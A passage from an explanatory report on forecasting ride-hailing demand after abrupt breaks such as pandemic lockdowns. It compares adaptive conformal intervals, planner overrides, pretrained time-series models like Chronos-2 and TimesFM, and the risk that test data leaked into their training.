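A company can also correct the interval around a forecast without changing the forecast itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a rule that widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Let α be the intended share of misses, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Let err(t) be 1 if outcome t falls outside its interval and 0 if it falls inside. The interval extends far enough on either side to cover a share 1 − α(t) of past errors, and after each outcome

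α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

Gibbs and Candès set the step size γ to 0.005. A miss then lowers α(t) by 0.0045, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α(t) stays level only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

They proved that, whatever the data do, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(T · γ)

This guarantee needs no assumption about the kind or size of the shift. With a starting value of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the limit is 181/T. After 100 forecasts, the limit is still above one, so it doesn't exclude any miss rate. After 1,000, the share of misses can still be 18 percentage points from the target. The limit falls to one point after 18,100 forecasts, about two years of hourly forecasts or 50 years of daily ones. The rule usually does better than these worst cases. A larger step tightens the limit but makes the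 width of the intervals vary more.

In the first days after a break, the intervals depend heavily on which past errors the company includes. Suppose it has a 90% interval for a daily forecast, no past error was above 40, and after a stay-at-home order every forecast is 70 too high. If it never adds new errors to the record, α(t) falls below zero after 23 misses in a row, and the adaptive rule then gives an infinitely wide interval. If it uses the errors of the last 100 days, the interval is wide enough to cover the error of 70 after seven misses, or after 11 without the adaptive rule. For a forecast of 100, that interval runs from 30 to 170, which is too wide to be much help.

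The guarantee does not apply to the next interval, to any particular city or hour, or to the width of the intervals. A useless rule that gave an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth would still miss exactly 10% of the time.

Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on the volatility of 12 stocks. It performed well for all of them, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when ordinary conformal intervals failed. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, about two years, which is too long to reveal a few bad weeks after a break.

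Later work has tried to improve coverage over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits for such periods, even if the forecaster does not know the size of the shift or changes the model. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method calculates past errors so that the intervals adapt faster, but its coverage guarantee still holds only in the long run.

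Methods that adapt faster often just widen their intervals. In simulations of a sudden break, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that two adaptive methods restored coverage mainly by widening every interval. A method that also accounted for differences in uncertainty between inputs reached the target coverage with much narrower intervals.

Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, add a model that predicts which state the series is in, so that the prediction intervals can change with the state. They report better coverage and faster adaptation on six synthetic and real data sets. This could help with a second lockdown, but before the first, a company's records contained no examples of that state.

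### Acting before the new data arrive

None of these methods would have lowered the forecast for the first Friday of a lockdown, because they all learn from the company's own past outcomes. Masserano and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't adjust to a shift until part of it is in the training data. Airbnb's gradual-transition model needed several months of data after the break. A company that wants to act earlier needs information from outside the series.

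Forecasters can put some outside information directly into a forecast. Lau explains that Google Maps uses local governments' data on road restrictions, including those due to COVID-19, and drivers' reports of closures. The software can route cars around a closed road without learning from earlier closures. Similarly, when Uber suspended pooled rides, its staff could have set the forecast for completed pooled trips to zero the same day.

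A general measure of movement, such as an index based on phone locations, is harder to use because someone has to estimate its effect on demand. Suppose the index varied between 95 and 105 in ordinary times, and the estimated effect was one extra request per point, give or take 0.3. If the index drops to 40, the model will forecast 60 fewer requests than at 100. The uncertainty in that effect alone could put the forecast off by 18 requests either way, even if the relation still holds far outside the range of the old data. The fixed models in Melbourne had pedestrian counts among their inputs and still forecast badly.

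The index is most useful for short-range forecasts because it may fall within a day of the order, while the small model's lag feature takes a week to respond. To forecast three months ahead, the company would also have to predict the index. The company would depend on a supplier that might change how it calculates the index or stop publishing it, and would need to monitor the index for faults like any other input.

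Staff can also override the model. When a government announces a stay-at-home order, a planner can replace the forecast with a guess based on cities or countries that issued similar orders earlier. This is the most direct way to change the forecast before any local data exist, but the accuracy of the guess depends on the planner.

The company can then combine the guess with new counts, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance). For example, a planner might guess 40 requests for the first Friday, with a standard deviation of 15, when the true average is 30. If counts have a standard deviation of 10 and the first one is exactly 30, the combined estimate is

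(40/15² + 30/10²)/(1/15² + 1/10²) ≈ 33

After four such counts, the estimate is 31. The guess is useful in the first week and has little influence a month later. If the planner is overconfident and gives the guess a standard deviation of 3, the estimate after four counts is still 37.

Such overconfidence is a real concern. Kremer and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that people forecasting demand tend to overreact to errors when conditions are stable and underreact when they are unstable. If Uber's planners behaved the same way, they would have made unnecessary changes in ordinary years and changed too little in March 2020.

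Overrides also take time. If a planner needs five minutes per city, 2,000 cities take 167 hours, and the work must be repeated whenever restrictions change. Setting one percentage for a group of cities could take less time, but American cities recovered at such different speeds in 2020 that a shared figure would have been wrong for many of them. An override can also become outdated if nobody removes it. If a planner cuts all forecasts to 30% of normal in April and the override is still in place in July, when demand has risen to 47%, there will be a shortage of drivers. To prevent this, the company can give each override an end date and store the model's own forecast next to the planner's, so that staff can see when the model's becomes more accurate.

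## Do pretrained forecasting models avoid the problem?

A pretrained forecasting model doesn't need refitting after a break. Its developers train it once on a large collection of unrelated time series. A company then gives it the recent history of its own series and gets a forecast without changing the model's parameters. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of estimating a new model for each data set. A pretrained model can follow a new level of demand once that level appears in the recent history, but it has no special way to foresee the first day of a lockdown.

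### From recent history to a forecast

Three prominent families of these models are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes the current Chronos, which has 120 million parameters (the values learned in training). *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced a model with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion data points. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) reports training on 36 million time series.

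Chronos-2 takes up to 8,192 past values and rescales them using their average and spread. It cuts them into short stretches, and a neural network compares these with each other and with any related series. The network then returns quantiles for each future step, which the software converts back to the original scale. For example, demand should fall below the 10% quantile one time in ten, so the 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% prediction interval. TimesFM-3 follows much the same steps and returns nine quantiles.

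The rescaling is the main reason to expect fast adaptation. If x is the window, m its average, s its standard deviation and g the trained network, the forecast is

f(x) = m + s · g((x − m)/s)

Suppose a window repeats the counts 80, 100 and 120, and after a 70% fall it repeats 24, 30 and 36. Rescaling turns both windows into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the network returns the same output for both. If that output is 1.22, the forecast is 120 requests before the fall and 36 after it. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) show in *Severe but Harmless* that multiplying every value in the window, or adding a constant to it, changes the forecast in exactly the same way. They confirmed this on the released versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, apart from small rounding errors. The small model from earlier would instead miss by 28 requests every week until someone changed its old average.

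This works only when the whole window comes from after the break. A window of 512 hourly values covers three weeks, but one of 8,192 covers 341 days. If a lockdown began in mid-March 2020, the longer window would still include some pre-lockdown data in February 2021. While the window includes data from both before and after the break, the forecast depends on how the network handles a sudden change in level. The company can choose a shorter window, but this removes information about weekly and yearly patterns. When Bishi and colleagues cut the window from 128 hours to 24 in a test on road traffic, the weekday error of both models more than doubled.

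### A window with no sign of the change

On the first Friday of a lockdown, the model's input window contains only ordinary weeks, so it forecasts an ordinary Friday. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) uses this limit to study New York's congestion charge. The researchers gave TimesFM only data from before the charge and used its forecast to estimate what travel would have been without the charge. They warn that the raw forecasts may be consistently too high or too low for some routes and stations.

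Bishi and colleagues' results for San Diego's roads show how the same limit affects accuracy. They gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 the previous 128 hours of traffic, a little over five days, and had them forecast the next three hours. Chronos-2's average error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the window probably explains the difference. At noon on a Saturday, the window reaches back only to early Monday, so the only weekend traffic it contains is from that Saturday morning. By Sunday, it includes all of Saturday.

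The table compares weekend errors, in vehicles per 15 minutes. The historical average predicts from past traffic at the same time of the week, and Graph WaveNet and DCRNN are neural networks trained on these roads.

| Model | Average miss at weekends |
|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.2 |
| Historical average | 21.6 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 23.8 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.7 |
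| Chronos-2 | 26.1 |
| DCRNN, trained on weekdays only | 29.0 |

A simple average beat both pretrained models, and a network trained on weekends beat everything else. The networks trained only on weekdays did about as badly as the pretrained ones. Accuracy depended most on whether a model's training data or input window included weekend traffic on these roads. A two-week window would always have included a weekend, but Bishi and colleagues report results only for shorter windows.

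Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends gave a lower overall error than either pretrained model alone. Choosing this split required past weekends on which to compare the models, and a company facing its first lockdown has no earlier lockdown on which to compare them.

Standard drift measures would have missed the weekend problem. Bishi and colleagues tested three kinds of shift in San Diego. The weekend shift was the smallest by these measures, but it was the only one that made the pretrained models less accurate. A drift monitor that compares raw values gives great weight to changes in level, which the rescaling removes.

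### Tests on the pandemic and other sudden changes

The most direct test of these models on data from the pandemic concerns New Zealand's economy. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) forecasts growth in gross domestic product (GDP) one quarter ahead, using earlier versions of Chronos and Moirai and a commercial model called TimeGPT. It compares these models with ARIMA, a standard statistical method, and with "persistence", which repeats the last value. The table shows scaled average errors, which can be compared within each period. Lower is better.

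| Model | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ARIMA | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| TimeGPT | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2.52 |
| Moirai, medium size | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

During the pandemic, Moirai's error was about a third of that of persistence, which repeats the last value. But Moirai was already far ahead in the calm years, so handling the pandemic better can explain only part of its lead. The largest Moirai model had about the same relative lead in both periods. For 2020 to 2022, neither Chronos nor TimeGPT had a statistically significant difference in error from the simple methods, which is unsurprising with only 12 quarters. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that pretrained models recover their accuracy faster than classical ones. For GDP this is true of Moirai, but TimeGPT's error after the pandemic was almost three times that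 of persistence.

Elsewhere the results vary with the data. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) finds that pretrained models beat fully trained classical ones on 18 of 30 data sets without refitting. On COVID-19 deaths, however, the best pretrained model's error was 5% larger than ARIMA's. *EpiCastBench* (2026) reports that TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the lowest median errors on a collection of epidemic series, although their advantage was less consistent on short series with many zeros, which resemble trip counts for a quiet zone at night. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) finds that earlier pretrained models did worse on cloud computing data than both a seasonal naive forecast and a linear model with online updating.

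A model's average error over a whole test can hide larger errors when conditions change. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on traffic speeds. The average error reached 11 miles per hour while traffic was switching between free flow and congestion, compared with 3 overall. During these transitions, the models' 90% prediction intervals contained as few as 55% of outcomes.

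Tests on artificial series suggest why transitions are difficult. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto pulled their forecasts toward the past average even on simple trends and cycles. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 tend to overestimate how long current conditions will last, and that they fail suddenly when a series switches between states. The two papers found different biases because they used different artificial series. After a lockdown cut demand, a pull toward the average would return forecasts to the old level too early, while a tendency to expect current conditions to last would help until demand began to recover.

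A company can also refit a pretrained model on its own data, which is called fine-tuning. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* reports less favourable results, particularly when data are scarce. Fine-tuning one Moirai model on 5% or less of the training data raised its scaled error on hospital data from 1.22 to between 20 and 26. Fine-tuning could therefore make forecasts much worse in the first weeks after a break, when new data are scarcest.

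### Store closures, rainfall and river levels

Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 both accept covariates, which are extra inputs such as holidays, promotions or weather forecasts. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a shop that closes for an extended period. Given only past sales, Chronos-2 produced very wide prediction intervals. With an added input for whether the shop was open, it kept the intervals narrow during the closure and forecast the return of sales on reopening. This is an advantage when the closure is planned.

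A first lockdown is harder to forecast because the lockdown variable L(t) has always been zero, so the history doesn't show its effect. The small model has the same problem. Ansari and colleagues tested a similar case by giving Chronos-2 a schedule of permanent promotions, which had never occurred in the history. The model forecast high sales with much wider intervals. That is a sensible response, but one example chosen by the model's developers doesn't show that the intervals would be wide enough in a lockdown.

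The evidence on how well these models use covariates is mixed. In a test on 1,582 German river basins, weather data raised Chronos-2's median score from 0.15 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. A specialist model trained on the same rivers scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it only after fine-tuning. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they used water levels at one point on the Delaware River to forecast levels about 100 miles away, with a delay of roughly 14 hours. The extra data reduced Chronos-2's error by 6%, compared with 24% for DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that ended up slightly more accurate than Chronos-2. If an index of people's movements fell a day before ride requests did, a small model fitted to both series might use the index to forecast the drop better than a pretrained model would.

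### The pandemic in the training data

A pretrained model released in 2025 or 2026 may have trained on data from March 2020, so a backtest on that month could measure what the model has already learned about the pandemic. Training an ordinary model only on earlier values of the same series prevents this. That precaution may not be enough for a pretrained model, because it also learns from other series, and the pandemic affected many of them at once.

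Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, measured the effect using the stock market crash of 2020. They trained two versions of a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices from several countries. The index data ended in December 2019 for one version and in December 2020 for the other. Both versions then forecast the American S&P 500, which neither had trained on. Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the other. After that, the two were almost equally accurate. Data on how other indices had moved during the crash improved the S&P 500 forecast, although those indices were a tiny part of the training data. One of them, the Dow Jones, is also American, so the advantage did not come only from foreign markets.

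The effect can be much larger when the series are closely related. Meyer and colleagues also describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in 2024, in which a model forecast metro trips without training on metro data. Its error was 43% lower when its training data included bus, road and train trips from the test period. A test on Uber's trips in March 2020 would have the same weakness if the model had trained on transit or traffic data from that month.

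Test data can also enter the training set directly. Meyer and colleagues traced the use of 401 data sets across 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had not been used to train any of them. Names don't reliably identify what a data set contains. For example, two public collections each include a ride-hailing data set for 2015 that cites the same source, but one holds Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. *It's TIME* (2026) notes that overlaps between training and test data are harder to find in series of numbers than in text, because numbers have no obvious meaning to search for.

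The newest models may have trained on data from the pandemic. The model card for Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists Wikipedia page views up to November 2023 among the training data. If these go back to early 2020, they record what people looked up during the first lockdowns. The Moirai model in the New Zealand test had also trained on economic and financial series, which may have included the pandemic. Leakage may not have caused its lead, but the possibility makes the result weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of shock.

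Meyer and colleagues propose testing models only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. *fev-bench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, relies on developers to report which of its data sets they trained on. Other benchmarks score forecasts made before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for 186 energy series, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores a model only on tasks issued after it joined. These designs prevent leakage, but they can test a model's response to a break only if one happens while they are running. A clean test on the first lockdown would need a model trained only on data from before 2020, like Meyer and colleagues' first version.

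### Reading the news

A government may announce a lockdown before it affects trip data, so a model that reads text could in principle react sooner. The model would have to forecast one-off events, such as whether a governor will issue a stay-at-home order by Friday, and also forecast requests in each zone and hour if the order takes effect.

A language model that can estimate the probability of a stay-at-home order can't necessarily predict how the order would affect ride requests. Suppose the model correctly gives the order a 50% chance, and a zone will have 30 requests with the order and 100 without it. The average forecast is 65, which will be wrong by 35 either way. Uber would do better to prepare for both outcomes, but to do that it needs to know that requests would fall to 30 under the order. A news report would contain the order's date and terms, but probably not its effect on ride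 requests at 6 p.m.

Leakage is an even more obvious problem for language models, since recent training text includes accounts of the 2020 lockdowns. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers can withhold documents dated after the forecast, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Testing models on events that haven't happened yet reduces the problem, but each question can be used only once. The review also notes that no benchmark yet combines numerical data as they stood when the forecast was made, a realistic decision, and a comparison with a specialist numerical model. Without such a test, a good record on event questions is weak evidence for using a language model to forecast hourly demand.

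### Use by ride-hailing and delivery companies

A limited search found no published results from a ride-hailing or delivery company that uses one of these models in operation. Jain and Sen list retail, finance, manufacturing and healthcare among the fields that have adopted TimesFM, but not transport. To predict travel times, Uber instead trains a model called DeepETT for its own road network and refits it every week.

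Speed and licensing would affect any decision to switch. Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor, so 100,000 zones would take about 13 minutes. TimesFM 2.5 forecast only about 15 series a second in Bishi and colleagues' tests, on different hardware. At that rate, 100,000 zones would take almost two hours, too long for an hourly forecast unless the company used several processors. TimesFM-3's model card specifies a non-commercial licence.

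A pretrained model may be most useful in a newly opened city, where a company has too little history to train its own. In an established city, the company could run one alongside its existing model and compare their errors after each abrupt change in demand. This would test both models on the company's own data, from dates that neither had trained on.
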